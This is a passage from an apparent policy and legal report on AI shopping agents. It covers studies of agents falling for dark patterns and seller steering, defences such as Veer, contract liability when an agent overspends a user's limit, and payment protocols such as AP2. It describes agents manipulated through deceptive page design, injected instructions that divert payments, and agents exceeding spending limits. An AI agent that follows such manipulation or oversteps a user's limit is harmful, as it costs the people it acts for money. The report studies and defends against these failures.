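Busch expects agents to be immune to shaming and emotional advertising. He thinks they may also resist nagging, countdown timers and fatigue from too many clicks, though he calls this benefit plausible but unproven. Cuvin and colleagues' results seem to count against this idea. They gave 200 people the same tasks as the agents, and the people fell for 31% of the tricks in the constructed set.

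| Type of trick | Worked on agents | Worked on people |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking costs or products into the order | 50–86% | 55% |
| Urgency | 50–88% | 23% |
| Misleading wording or layout | 47–66% | 23% |
| Claims of popularity | 60–94% | 18% |
| Obstructing the choice the user wants | 86–100% | 44% |
| Presenting an unwanted step as required | 46–72% | 34% |

Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *SusBench*, found that AI agents and people fell for website tricks at almost the same rate. They inserted tricks into the live pages of 55 consumer websites and gave 313 tasks to five agents, while 29 people each did a sample of the tasks. People avoided 67.5% of the tricks and the agents 62% to 68%. Both groups did well against shaming, which the agents avoided 83% to 97% of the time and people 85%, but badly against covert tricks. Agents avoided pre-ticked options only 13% to 37% of the time,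 compared with 44% for people, and uncovered hidden information 8% to 15% of the time, compared with 18% for people.

The two studies' results for fake popularity differ sharply, with agents in SusBench avoiding it at least 92% of the time. A likely reason is that the claims promoted different things. In SusBench, a claim could promote an extra the agent had no reason to want, such as a free trial with a "No, thanks" button beside it. In DECEPTICON, it could bear on which product to buy, so an agent might treat it as useful evidence. This explanation fits the finding that GPT-4o was not swayed by audio experts who praised a coffee machine. Agents mostly resist emotional pressure to accept something irrelevant, but they have trouble ignoring a false reason to prefer one dishwasher over another.

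Urgency also gives mixed results. A low-stock label had almost no effect in the experiments on product listings, but urgency often worked in DECEPTICON, where it could appear as a pop-up with a button to click. Obstruction defeated agents about twice as often as people, even though software doesn't get tired. Cuvin and colleagues suspect that a strong habit of following instructions leads agents to go along with whatever obstacles the page presents.

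Whether some tricks work depends on how the agent's software reads a page, which matters little to a human shopper. In SusBench, some agents received screenshots in which software had outlined the buttons. The outline sometimes left out the small word "Advertisement" above a fake button, and these agents avoided disguised advertisements only 45% to 69% of the time, compared with 84% for agents that saw the plain screenshot. But the agents with outlined buttons did better against pop-ups with a barely visible close button, which they nearly always dismissed, while the others did so only 66% of the time.

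How an agent compares with people also depends on which people are studied. Guo and colleagues' participants had a median age of 25, were well educated and shopped online every week. Earlier research cited in the study found that older and less educated consumers were more susceptible to dark patterns, so an agent that only matches a young, experienced shopper could still protect some users better than they would protect themselves.

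### Newer models do better, until the catalogue grows

In 2025, more capable models did not seem to be safer from manipulation. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) tested agents in 88 scenarios with one trick each. The two most susceptible agents fell for 72.3% and 69.3% of the tricks, and were also among the best at completing tasks. Cuvin and colleagues found that tricks worked on the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model 38.5% of the time and on the largest 73.7%. Part of that difference may be due to the small model's limited ability, since in at least half of its runs it neither finished the task nor fell for the trick. But Gemini 2.5 Flash also became easier to manipulate when it reasoned for longer. In one case it dismissed an urgent pop-up for an air fryer, but later treated the pop-up as a sign that the product was good.

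In a 2026 study, Li and colleagues built nine simulated marketplaces and gave buying agents 52 tasks, each with exactly one best product for the user. They then introduced eight methods of steering the agents, including sponsored placement, delayed costs and popularity claims. All the product information was true, and the agents could find all of it before buying. Across five model families, steering cut the share of purchases that were the best product from 78.6% to 17.3%. For the strongest model, GPT-5.6-Sol with little reasoning, the share fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

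Under steering in the general store, GPT-5 with little reasoning never bought the best product. GPT-5.5 bought it 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6-Sol 51.7%, or 90.0% when Sol reasoned at length. When each method was tested alone on Sol with little reasoning, sponsored placement lowered the score from 100% to 63.3%, biased search ranking to 75.0% and delayed costs to 83.3%. The other five methods, including scarcity and popularity claims, each lowered it by 10 points or less. This partly supports Busch, because the pressure tactics lowered the score much less than control over what the agent saw first.

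Li and colleagues then enlarged the catalogue to 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. Without steering, Sol reasoning at length found the best product 90% of the time. With steering, it failed in all 50 runs, each time stopping at the first page and buying something that met the user's basic requirements but wasn't the best. A near miss counts the same as a terrible purchase in this scoring. Still, large shops return thousands of results, so this test may be closer to real shopping than the smaller one.

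Even the order in which the user listed preferences affected the choice. When Li and colleagues gave Sol two equally important preferences, it bought the inspected product that was best on the first one in 45 of 50 runs. When they swapped the order, it bought the product that was best on the preference now listed first in 41 of 50 runs. A consumer who asks for a quiet, cheap dishwasher may get a different machine from one who asks for a cheap, quiet one.

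### What defences achieve and what they cost

The simplest defence is to add a warning about dark patterns to the agent's instructions. In DECEPTICON, this reduced their success by 12% on average. Adding a second model to inspect each page and point out suspicious elements reduced it by 28.6%, though this helped less with misleading wording than the warning did.

*Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) compares defences for agents running on GPT-5.6-Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model. The paper's own system, Veer, predicts the effect of the agent's next click. If the shop has quietly added a warranty to the basket, for example, Veer removes it before letting the agent check out. The table shows how some of the defences performed on 315 deceptive shopping tests.

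| Defence | Trick worked | Task completed | Completed without the trick working |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Warning in the instructions | 26.7% | 43.8% | 31.7% |
| Second model inspecting pages | 12.4% | 35.2% | 29.5% |
| VIGIL | 9.5% | 10.2% | 5.4% |
| SafePred | 38.1% | 58.1% | 38.7% |
| Veer | 0.3% | 41.0% | 41.0% |

VIGIL, a general safety system for agents, blocked most tricks but completed almost no tasks. SafePred, which predicts the risks of an action, helped the agent finish more tasks but didn't make it any harder to trick. Veer completed somewhat fewer tasks overall than an undefended agent, because 90 tests defined no safe way to finish. On the other 225, Veer completed 57.3%, compared with 50.2% for the undefended agent, and no trick worked on it.

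Li and colleagues tried to keep agents from ending their search too early. Their system makes the agent write down the user's requirements before browsing and keep them fixed. It also provides a checking tool that requires the agent to justify that it has searched enough and that no missing fact could change its choice. In the general store, the system raised GPT-5.6-Terra's share of best purchases under steering from 11.7% to 66.7%, but the agent took 2.6 times as long. In the large catalogue, it raised Sol's share from zero to 80%. Putting the same advice in the agent's instructions took 2.2 times as long but raised Terra's share only to 30.0%, so extra time alone doesn't explain the gain.

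Small models benefit much less from the same system. Qwen3.5-27B, which a consumer might run on her own computer for privacy, reached only 4.2% with it, and 22.9% after special training.

*Toolflation* recommends that marketplaces check sellers' claims against how the products perform. Marketplaces could also collect several offers and deliver them together, which should remove much of the advantage of answering first. Neither measure would help when the marketplace profits from steering the buying agent, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiments.

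## Is the consumer bound by the deal the agent made?

Suppose a buying agent pays $720 for a dishwasher after its user set a limit of $600, and the shop says it has a contract with her. Whether it does depends on how the law treats the software. If the software is a tool, its acts count as the user's own, just as a letter is hers even though a printer produced it. If it is like a human agent, such as a buyer sent to an auction, it can commit her only within its authority. Statutes mostly take the tool approach, while some newer proposals borrow from agency law.

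### How authority works

In agency law, the principal is the person who gives the instructions. A human agent has actual authority to do whatever he reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what she has told him. Some of this authority is implied, so someone sent to buy a dishwasher can usually agree to a delivery date without asking. But if the principal has set a clear limit of $600, the agent has no actual authority to pay $720, however good the machine is.

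Apparent authority depends on what the seller reasonably believes, and the belief must come from something the principal did. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the example of a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she can agree to new products on the bar's behalf. Her word alone wouldn't give her apparent authority, but the owner made her the manager, and managers normally place such orders. If the owner had privately forbidden her to spend more than $600, the bar would probably still have to honour an ordinary order for $720.

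A principal can also approve an unauthorised deal afterwards, which is called ratification. To do so, she has to know the important facts and accept the whole deal. A consumer who sees the $720 charge and then has the dishwasher installed has probably ratified the purchase. She can't keep the machine and insist on paying $600.

US courts can't easily apply these rules to software. The courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Under the Restatement, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else and under that person's control. A program is not a person and cannot agree to anything, so the Restatement classes it as an instrument of whoever uses it. If the program malfunctions in a way nobody expected, its user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty instrument.

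A human agent who exceeds his authority usually has to compensate the seller, because he implicitly promised that he had the authority to make the deal. The seller cannot recover anything from an AI agent, which has no money and cannot be sued. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer science has given too little thought to the third parties who deal with an agent, although they are central to agency law.

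### The $720 purchase under each approach

If the agent is a tool, the consumer herself ordered a $720 dishwasher. Her limit was a setting on her own equipment, so it doesn't restrict what she can agree to buy. She has only the defences available to anyone who orders something by mistake. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly about access to Amazon's site through the Comet browser.

If the law treats the software like a human agent, the software had no actual authority to pay $720, so the shop must rely on apparent authority. The shop could point out that she gave the agent her card and perhaps accepted its earlier orders. It's unclear how much this proves, since a working card shows that the agent may buy something but not how much it may spend. Still, a court would probably be reluctant to let her enforce a spending limit she hadn't disclosed against a shop that saw nothing unusual.

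Sometimes the seller doesn't know it is dealing with an agent, as Amazon said about Comet. The seller then can't have relied on the agent's apparent authority. For human agents, the Restatement covers this case with a separate rule. A principal the seller didn't know about can't rely on private instructions that give her agent less authority than a seller would normally expect.

| What happened | Software as a tool | Software as an agent |
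|---|---|---|
| The shop had no way to know the limit | The deal binds her | The deal probably binds her, if her conduct suggested that the agent could spend this much |
| The shop knew about the $600 limit | The deal binds her unless the law of mistake releases her | The deal does not bind her |
| She learned the price and kept the machine | The deal binds her | The deal binds her, because she ratified it |

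The approaches therefore differ most when the shop knew the limit. Agents' habit of revealing their user's limit otherwise costs consumers money, but here it can help them. If an agent reveals the $600 limit and then pays $720, the shop can hardly claim it believed the agent had authority to pay that much.

The court's choice of approach matters much less for the $580 machine that turns out to be noisy. The agent stayed within the budget and had reason to think the machine was quiet, so a human agent in its place would have had authority to buy it. The consumer has to challenge the seller's false statement instead.

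The tool approach gives shops certainty, because they can rely on an order without investigating the instructions behind it. The consumer, who chose to use an agent, can try to recover her loss from the provider. But she can't inspect the agent's software or correct its faults, so this approach makes her responsible for mistakes she has little power to prevent. The agency approach gives her limit some legal force. If it protected her even when the shop couldn't have known about the limit, though, more shops would have reason to block agents.

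### What the US statutes settle

The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, which the Massachusetts General Court enacted as *Automated transactions; contracts*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the result. The official commentary explains that the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machines.

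The consumer can't escape the purchase just by showing that no human reviewed it. But section 14 only establishes that software can make a contract. Ordinary contract law still determines the contract's terms, and the Act leaves the law of mistake in place.

The commentary takes the tool approach, describing an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own and holding its user generally responsible for the results. But the drafters also foresaw that software might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left courts free to consider such abilities when interpreting the definition of an electronic agent. A court that wanted to give weight to the $600 limit would therefore have some room to do so.

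The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds little. Under the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* (2010), nobody can reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound." The Act doesn't define when an action is attributable, so a court must look to other law. It also lets a state replace this rule by adopting UETA, as nearly all states have.

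### When the machine makes the mistake

The Future of Privacy Forum applies UETA's rule on uncorrected errors (section 10) to buying agents, but the rule's wording is narrower than the Forum suggests. It covers an error that an individual makes while dealing with *another person's* electronic agent. Suppose a consumer orders 11 dishwashers instead of one through a shop's automated checkout, which gives her no chance to fix the mistake. She can cancel if she promptly tells the shop, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and hasn't used or benefited from them.

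In the $720 purchase, the consumer's agent made the error, and according to the commentary, this part of section 10 doesn't cover mistakes by machines. It also may not help a consumer who types $6,000 into her own buying agent when she means $600. That is a human error, but the rule applies to dealings with "another person's" agent, and this agent acts for her. She could argue that the agent belongs to the provider that runs it. That reading is possible, but it makes the rest of the rule awkward, because she would have to return the dishwasher to the provider even though it came from the shop.

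Another part of section 10 does cover machine errors. If the consumer and the shop agreed to use a security procedure that detects errors, and only she followed it, she can avoid the effect of an error that the shop would have caught by following it too. In the commentary's example, a buyer orders 100 widgets but the buyer's own computer changes the order to 1,000. A shop that agreed to check orders against a signed spending limit, but skipped the check, might fall under this rule. But the rule applies only to transmission errors, so the shop could answer that it received exactly the order the agent sent.

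Outside these two rules, the ordinary law of mistake applies, and UETA doesn't allow a contract to exclude it. In US law, a party who was the only one mistaken can usually cancel only if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, made the deal materially worse for her, and was not a risk she had accepted. She must also show that the other side knew of the mistake, had reason to know of it, or caused it, or that enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. Holding the consumer to a price 20% above her budget for a machine that is worth the money is probably not unconscionable, so her best chance is to show that the shop had reason to know of the mistake.

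### What a seller knows when only its software was there

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide what a company knew when its program made the deal. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program. In April 2017, an oversight at Quoine cut off the exchange's supply of outside market prices, and most of the usual orders disappeared. The exchange's software then began closing the positions of some customers who had traded with borrowed currency, which meant buying ether for them at whatever price was available. B2C2's program was offering ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

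Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. The programs were deterministic, so the same inputs always produced the same output. Four of the five judges reasoned that such a program has no knowledge of its own, so they looked at the programmer's state of mind from the time he wrote it until the trades. They asked whether he had thought no one would pay 10 bitcoin except by mistake, and had meant to profit from that. He had chosen the price as a fallback in case market data ran out, and the majority found that he hadn't meant to exploit a mistake. They also held that the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

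Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He thought such a trader would have realised immediately that something had gone badly wrong.

This disagreement matters when agents bargain. Suppose the buying agent tells the selling agent that it can't go above $600, then accepts $720 a few messages later. The consumer would probably lose on the majority's approach, because the selling agent's programmers had never heard of her and hadn't planned to exploit her agent's mistake. She might win on Mance's approach, because a reasonable salesperson reading the messages would have noticed the contradiction. Agency law would normally treat a human salesperson's knowledge as the shop's.

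Mance's approach seems better suited to language models. The majority could consider the programmer's state of mind because the program carried out rules he had written. Nobody writes a rule for every answer a language model might give, so a court can learn little about a particular sale from the developers' intentions. *Quoine* doesn't bind courts in the US or UK, but English judges may find it persuasive because Singapore's contract law developed from English law.

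### The UN model law

UNCITRAL (2025), the UN commission that drafts model laws for international trade, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it. Article 7 starts from the tool approach. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.

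The official guide suggests identifying this person through questions such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, and who benefited. These questions could have different answers, because the provider controls much of how a buying agent works. But the guide accounts for people using systems that another company runs, and the user doesn't have to know about each step. The dishwasher purchase would almost certainly be the consumer's.

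Attribution only identifies the person behind an action. Article 8, which is optional, deals with unexpected actions, including those caused by programming errors or outside interference. Under it, the shop can't rely on the $720 order if the consumer couldn't reasonably have expected her agent to place it and the shop knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it.

A consumer with a good agent should be able to show that she couldn't have expected the overspending, since the best recent models almost never break a price limit. This would be harder for someone who chose a small model with a reputation for overspending. It is more difficult to show that the shop should have known about the overspending, since $720 is an ordinary price for a dishwasher. She would have a much stronger case on this point if the agent had ordered 72 dishwashers.

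Article 8 therefore also depends on what the seller knew. UNCITRAL considered a rule for deciding a party's state of mind when software acts for it, possibly based on how the system was designed and deployed, but left the question to judges. Article 8 also applies only if the parties haven't agreed otherwise. A shop could therefore try to exclude it in its terms and conditions, though laws against unfair terms might prevent this in consumer sales.

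Freshfields' *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act Part 6* (2025) reports that the European Commission has signalled it may use the Model Law as a basis for regulation. According to Busch, a Commission expert group is also helping to write model contract terms that will draw on the Model Law.

### The European Law Institute's consumer rules

The European Law Institute, an independent non-profit organisation, has proposed rules specifically for consumers, but they are not law. Its *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) announced them in May 2025, a month after the institute's fellows adopted them. Twigg-Flesner (2023), one of the project's leaders, had earlier listed unexpected decisions by such software as part of a "big question" for the rules to address, in *Algorithmic Contracts and Consumer Law*.

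The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) explains that Article 22 of the Institute's rules limits the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. Paying $720 despite a $600 limit looks like a clear example. Under the Institute's rules, that purchase might not be the consumer's, whereas under UNCITRAL's rules it would still be hers, although the shop might be unable to rely on it.

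The Institute describes this test in terms of how the assistant behaved, which suggests that the consumer could escape the contract even if the shop did not know she had set a limit. At the webinar, law professor Sophia Tang raised concerns about fairness to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. She also questioned whether the Institute's approach differs from agency law, since the Institute calls assistants tools but gives them agent-like features in its rules.

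Tang has a point, because an assistant whose actions stop counting as the consumer's when it departs from reasonable expectations is a lot like a human agent who exceeds his authority. The main difference may be that agency law protects an innocent seller through apparent authority. If Article 22 has no equivalent, it would protect consumers better than agency law does but leave innocent sellers worse off. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, praised the project's contribution to legal certainty but warned that some of its provisions may impose overly rigid obligations.

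Another rule, Article 6, should make such disputes less common. It requires the supplier to build in a way for the consumer to confirm or object to what the assistant does, or to opt out entirely. A consumer who has seen and confirmed a price of $720 would struggle to argue that the purchase was unexpected.

### Can an agent acknowledge the duty to pay?

In the EU, the consumer may not be bound, regardless of the agent's authority or what the shop knew. For online purchases that require payment, Article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive requires the trader to clearly show the consumer certain information directly before she orders, including the product's main characteristics and the total price. The trader must also make sure she explicitly acknowledges that the order obliges her to pay. If she orders by pressing a button, its label must read "order with obligation to pay" or something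 equally clear. If the trader breaks the rules on acknowledgement, the contract does not bind her.

Courts have applied the rule strictly. In a 2022 case about a hotel booking, the EU's Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count, not the text around it. If only a human can give the acknowledgement, a purchase that an agent completes alone may never bind an EU consumer, even when the agent buys what she wanted at a good price. If the agent can give it for her, the rule offers little protection against overspending, because the agent can acknowledge a price of $720 as easily as one of $600.

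Busch considers it unclear whether an agent can meaningfully acknowledge the obligation to pay or whether the consumer must confirm separately. He counts this among the most urgent gaps in EU consumer law and suggests that the law may need to make clear that an agent's acknowledgement is enough. The problem is greatest when agents exchange data directly with a shop's systems, because they never encounter a button. An agent that browses the shop's website can click the same correctly labelled button as a human customer, and the shop may not be able to tell the two apart.

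Freshfields, a law firm, argues that the order button is irrelevant to automated contracts and that traders who allow such contracts shouldn't have to provide one. German courts ruled that Amazon's Dash Button, a small device that reordered a household product when someone pressed it, didn't properly inform buyers about the product and its price. A Munich court also objected that the button lacked the required wording about payment. These rulings show that courts don't waive consumer rules just because a new way of ordering is convenient. But a person pressed the Dash Button for each order, so the rulings don't settle whether software can acknowledge an obligation to pay on someone's behalf.

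The UK has a similar rule in its Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013. *AI shopping agents*, by another law firm, CMS, argues that it makes little sense to apply the rule when a consumer deliberately lets an agent choose and buy, for example by asking for any blue T-shirt in her size for between £30 and £40. CMS compares this to letting a personal assistant or relative shop online with her card. It suggests that regulators might accept a purchase in which the shop gives the required information only to the agent.

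The comparison is persuasive for purchases within the consumer's instructions. Someone who tells an agent to spend up to $600 on a dishwasher already knows she'll have to pay, so a warning adds little. The comparison is weaker for the $720 purchase, because she never agreed to pay that much and a warning that only the agent reads can't alert her. A sensible rule might accept the agent's acknowledgement up to her limit but require her own above it. Article 8(2) doesn't make this distinction, and a shop could follow such a rule only if it knew her limit.

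Many consumers in the EU and UK won't need to resolve this question, because they can usually cancel an online purchase of goods within 14 days without giving a reason. The US has no general equivalent for online purchases, so a buyer there depends more on the shop's return policy or on disputing the card charge.

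## What do the shopping and payment protocols record about the consumer's instructions?

Whether the consumer has to pay for a $720 dishwasher often depends on what she told her agent and who else knew about it. Several new protocols, which are shared rules for the messages that computers exchange, could supply evidence of both. Some let a buying agent carry a signed mandate that shops and payment companies can check. The mandate is signed with a secret digital key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which key signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

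### What each protocol does

Two of the main protocols handle the shopping itself. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. According to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, the protocol connects an AI assistant directly to a shop's checkout and to a Stripe payment token. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), from Google, Shopify and others, covers the whole purchase, including order updates after checkout, and lets people buy inside Google's Gemini.

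The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in the same month as OpenAI's protocol, is designed to record what the consumer has authorised. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* presents AP2 as a layer that shops can add to UCP if they want agents to buy while the consumer is away. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, which replace passwords. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is using it as a starting point for a standard, so the details may change.

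Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly identifies the agent. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the agent signs its request, and the shop checks the signature to confirm that the request came from a Visa-approved agent and that nobody altered it on the way. A shop could use this check to admit agents it trusts and block unknown bots, but it doesn't prevent an approved agent from buying the wrong dishwasher.

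Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, is closer to AP2. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 defines how a consumer's permission is created and shared, while Verifiable Intent provides the proof. Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent* describes two layers of proof. In the first, a credential lasting about a year ties the consumer's email address and the last four digits of her card to a key on her device. In the second, that key signs either a final purchase or a set of limits for the agent. Mastercard has published the specification and plans to build it into its agent payment programme, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*.

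### Buying the dishwasher while the consumer watches

Suppose the agent finds a dishwasher for $580 and the consumer is available to approve it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out what happens next:

1. The shop signs a checkout, which lists the items and the price and commits the shop to fulfilling the order.
2. The agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what she is buying, and the payment mandate gives the amount, the payee and the card.
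3. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved, shows her both. She approves with a check such as a fingerprint, and the software signs them.
4. Her wallet provider checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop compares the mandate with its own cart, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that cart.
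6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

Both mandates include a hash of the checkout, a short code computed from its contents. If someone later changed the model or the price, the code would no longer match. The shop sees what she bought, while the wallet provider and card network see what she agreed to pay, and they need to combine these records only in a dispute.

AP2 allows two kinds of signature. A bank or wallet can issue the consumer a credential with its own key, or the agent provider can sign on her behalf after she approves. The second option is simpler, but a court would then rely on the provider's word that she saw the screen and agreed, even if her dispute is with that provider. The documentation's examples of purchases made while the consumer is absent use a provider's key.

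### Buying it while she is away

If the consumer won't be there to approve the purchase, the agent first has to tell her how it has interpreted her request. She then signs "open" mandates, which set limits on the purchase instead of specifying its final details. An open checkout mandate can list acceptable products and shops. An open payment mandate can set a maximum price, a total budget, permitted cards and a range of dates. Each mandate includes the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use it, and should expire as soon as practical. In one example, permission to spend up to $200 on a pair of trainers lasts an hour.

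When the agent finds a suitable dishwasher, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase and sends them with the open ones. The wallet provider must then compare the price with the signed maximum. If the agent tries to pay $720 against a $600 limit, the wallet provider must refuse to release a token. Ordinary software makes this comparison, so the agent can't persuade it to allow a higher price. A shop that is unsure whether a product meets the consumer's conditions can also ask her to approve the purchase herself.

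The shop doesn't need to see the $600 limit, because the limit is in the payment mandate. This protects her bargaining position. But if the purchase goes through at $720 despite the limit, she will find it harder to show that the shop knew her agent was exceeding its authority. A shop that processes its own payments might see the limit, though only after it has committed to a price.

Version 0.2 defines the maximum price in cents, so a $600 limit should appear as 60000, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. A wallet that misread 60000 as dollars would let the agent spend up to $60,000.

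### What a bank or court could read later

In a dispute, an investigator can check the signatures, recompute the hash and match the receipts to the mandates. The documents show what the consumer signed, what the shop offered and which companies accepted the purchase. If a $720 payment went through despite a signed $600 maximum, the documents would show the breach and which company's check had failed. Card networks have their own rules on who pays for such a failure, including a Visa rule on the cardholder's responsibility.

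This only works if the mandate states the limit the consumer set. The agent drafts the mandate, so it could write $750 when she typed $600. If she approves it without noticing, the signed record supports the higher figure. If she is present and approves a $720 checkout, the record likewise supports $720, whatever she told the agent earlier. AP2 doesn't cover how the agent works out what she wants, so her original request may exist only in the provider's logs.

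The consumer may also have trouble getting the evidence. Under AP2, her agent and the shop should be able to supply the checkout mandate, and her agent and the payment companies should be able to supply the payment mandate. But the protocol doesn't specify how long they must keep these documents, how she can obtain them or how a dispute should proceed. If her dispute is with her agent's provider, she may have to ask that provider for the proof.

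### What the signed record leaves out

The current version of AP2 has no standard way for a consumer to sign a requirement that a dishwasher be quiet. The standard limits on products are lists of specific items, so the agent has to turn her request into a list of models it believes are quiet. If the seller's noise figure was false, the record shows that she approved a particular machine, which could help the seller. Developers can define new kinds of limit, such as a maximum of 44 decibels, but the software would probably check the limit against the seller's own product data, and a shop that didn't recognise it would have to reject the purchase.

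Verifiable Intent has much the same gap. According to a draft that individuals submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, Verifiable Intent's limits cover shops, items, payees, amounts, budgets and repeat purchases. The draft argues that these limits can't show whether conditions outside the transaction were right when the agent acted, though its authors have an interest in promoting their own addition.

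The record also won't show whether the seller misled the agent. In AP2's sample checkout, the shop signs the product's name, price, shipping and return terms, but nothing about how well the product works. If a selling agent claims in conversation that the dishwasher runs at 40 decibels, that claim may appear only in the companies' logs. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends that providers keep logs of what an agent decided, when and why. It says these could help a company show that the user had authorised the agent. That gives providers a reason to keep the logs, but not necessarily to give them to a user with a complaint. Meta, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others are developing a standard for how personal agents deal with businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). That standard could include a requirement for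 a signed copy of the seller's claims.

The AP2 documentation assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every AI agent as a possible attacker. It acknowledges that an injected instruction could make the agent choose a bad product, and relies on the signed limits to cap the loss. In Microsoft's simulated market, injections diverted payments to strangers. A signed list of permitted shops would prevent that, but it wouldn't help if the attacker was on the list. An attacker who reaches the agent before the consumer signs could also influence what goes into the mandate, and her only protection would then be to notice the problem on the screen before signing.

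These documents don't show whether a price is collusive. In case B, the consumer pays an inflated $560, but every signature is valid and the payment is within her limit. To detect the overcharge, someone would need prices from many sellers over time, and a mandate covers only one purchase.

### Budgets that run for months

A signed document also can't keep track of spending by itself. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets her agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. After three purchases within the budget, the fourth may exceed it, even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. AP2 lets her set such a budget, but someone has to add up the earlier purchases, which is difficult if several payment companies each see only some of them.

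EMVCo (2026), which writes technical specifications for card payments, published a draft framework for this problem on 1 September and took comments until the end of the month. The draft proposes "Intent Services", through which authorised companies could register, look up and update a consumer's instructions before, during and after a purchase. Before approving the fourth grocery order, a bank could then see that it would exceed the budget. The service is meant to complement signed evidence such as Verifiable Intent.

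The drawback is a shared record of what people have told their agents to buy, which is more sensitive than a list of card payments. AP2 deliberately gives each company only the details it needs, and EMVCo would have to preserve that separation. The framework is also only a basis for possible specifications. EMVCo may later add ways to identify the agent and to flag payments made by agents, which would help a bank recognise that an agent made a disputed purchase.

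### Putting consumer law into the protocols

Busch proposes building consumer protection into the protocols, which he calls "compliance by protocol". EU law already regulates the design of shopping websites, for example by requiring a button for withdrawing from a contract. Under his proposal, protocols such as UCP and AP2 would have to include the required product information, the consumer's consent and a route for disputes. He also suggests a "withdrawal API", a standard way for software to withdraw from a contract, and circuit-breakers that would require the consumer to confirm a purchase again if it is above a certain price or involves certain products.

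AP2 could support much of this. It does not prescribe the contents of the shop's signed checkout, so lawmakers could require it to include the noise level and the withdrawal terms. Its procedure for bringing the consumer back to approve a purchase could serve as a circuit-breaker.

An open payment mandate could make it practical for EU law to accept a consumer's acknowledgement that she must pay, valid only up to her limit. She would sign in person for up to $600, for example, and the wallet provider would enforce the limit without the shop having to know it. The law would probably need amending first.

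Software can confirm that the shop has filled in the noise level, but not that the figure is true. Compliance by protocol would therefore work better for consent and withdrawal than for deception. It would still help with deception indirectly, because a seller that has signed a false figure can't later deny giving it.

### Who writes the standards

The companies writing these standards will gain or lose from what goes into them. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance group working on payments, and its group on agent authentication launched with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. None of these chairs comes from a consumer organisation. The card networks also collectively own EMVCo. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, notes that donating the protocol also helps Google remain deeply embedded in the field. Busch's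 paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though CERRE says they are not responsible for the paper's contents.

These interests don't always conflict with the consumer's. Banks and card networks want fewer disputed payments, so they have reason to enforce a spending limit. Shops want proof that the buyer agreed. AP2 serves both aims well, and UCP's *AP2 Mandates* describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds. No equivalent document records what the seller told the buyer's agent. Easy withdrawal and signed product claims would mostly cost sellers money, so a voluntary standard will probably add them late, if at all.

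This is a reason to make such features mandatory, as Busch proposes, but also a reason not to let the industry decide what counts as consent. Otherwise, Visa and Mastercard would help define the proof that a cardholder agreed to a purchase and also write the rules for disputes about it. Lawmakers could specify what a protocol must record and who can obtain the record, and leave the data format to engineers.

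An independent signer would also help, because the evidence wouldn't have to come from the company that supplied the agent. AP2 already allows a separate wallet to show the consumer her mandate and sign it. *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the FIDO Alliance and the European project WE BUILD see the EU's digital identity wallet as part of the foundation for trusted agents.

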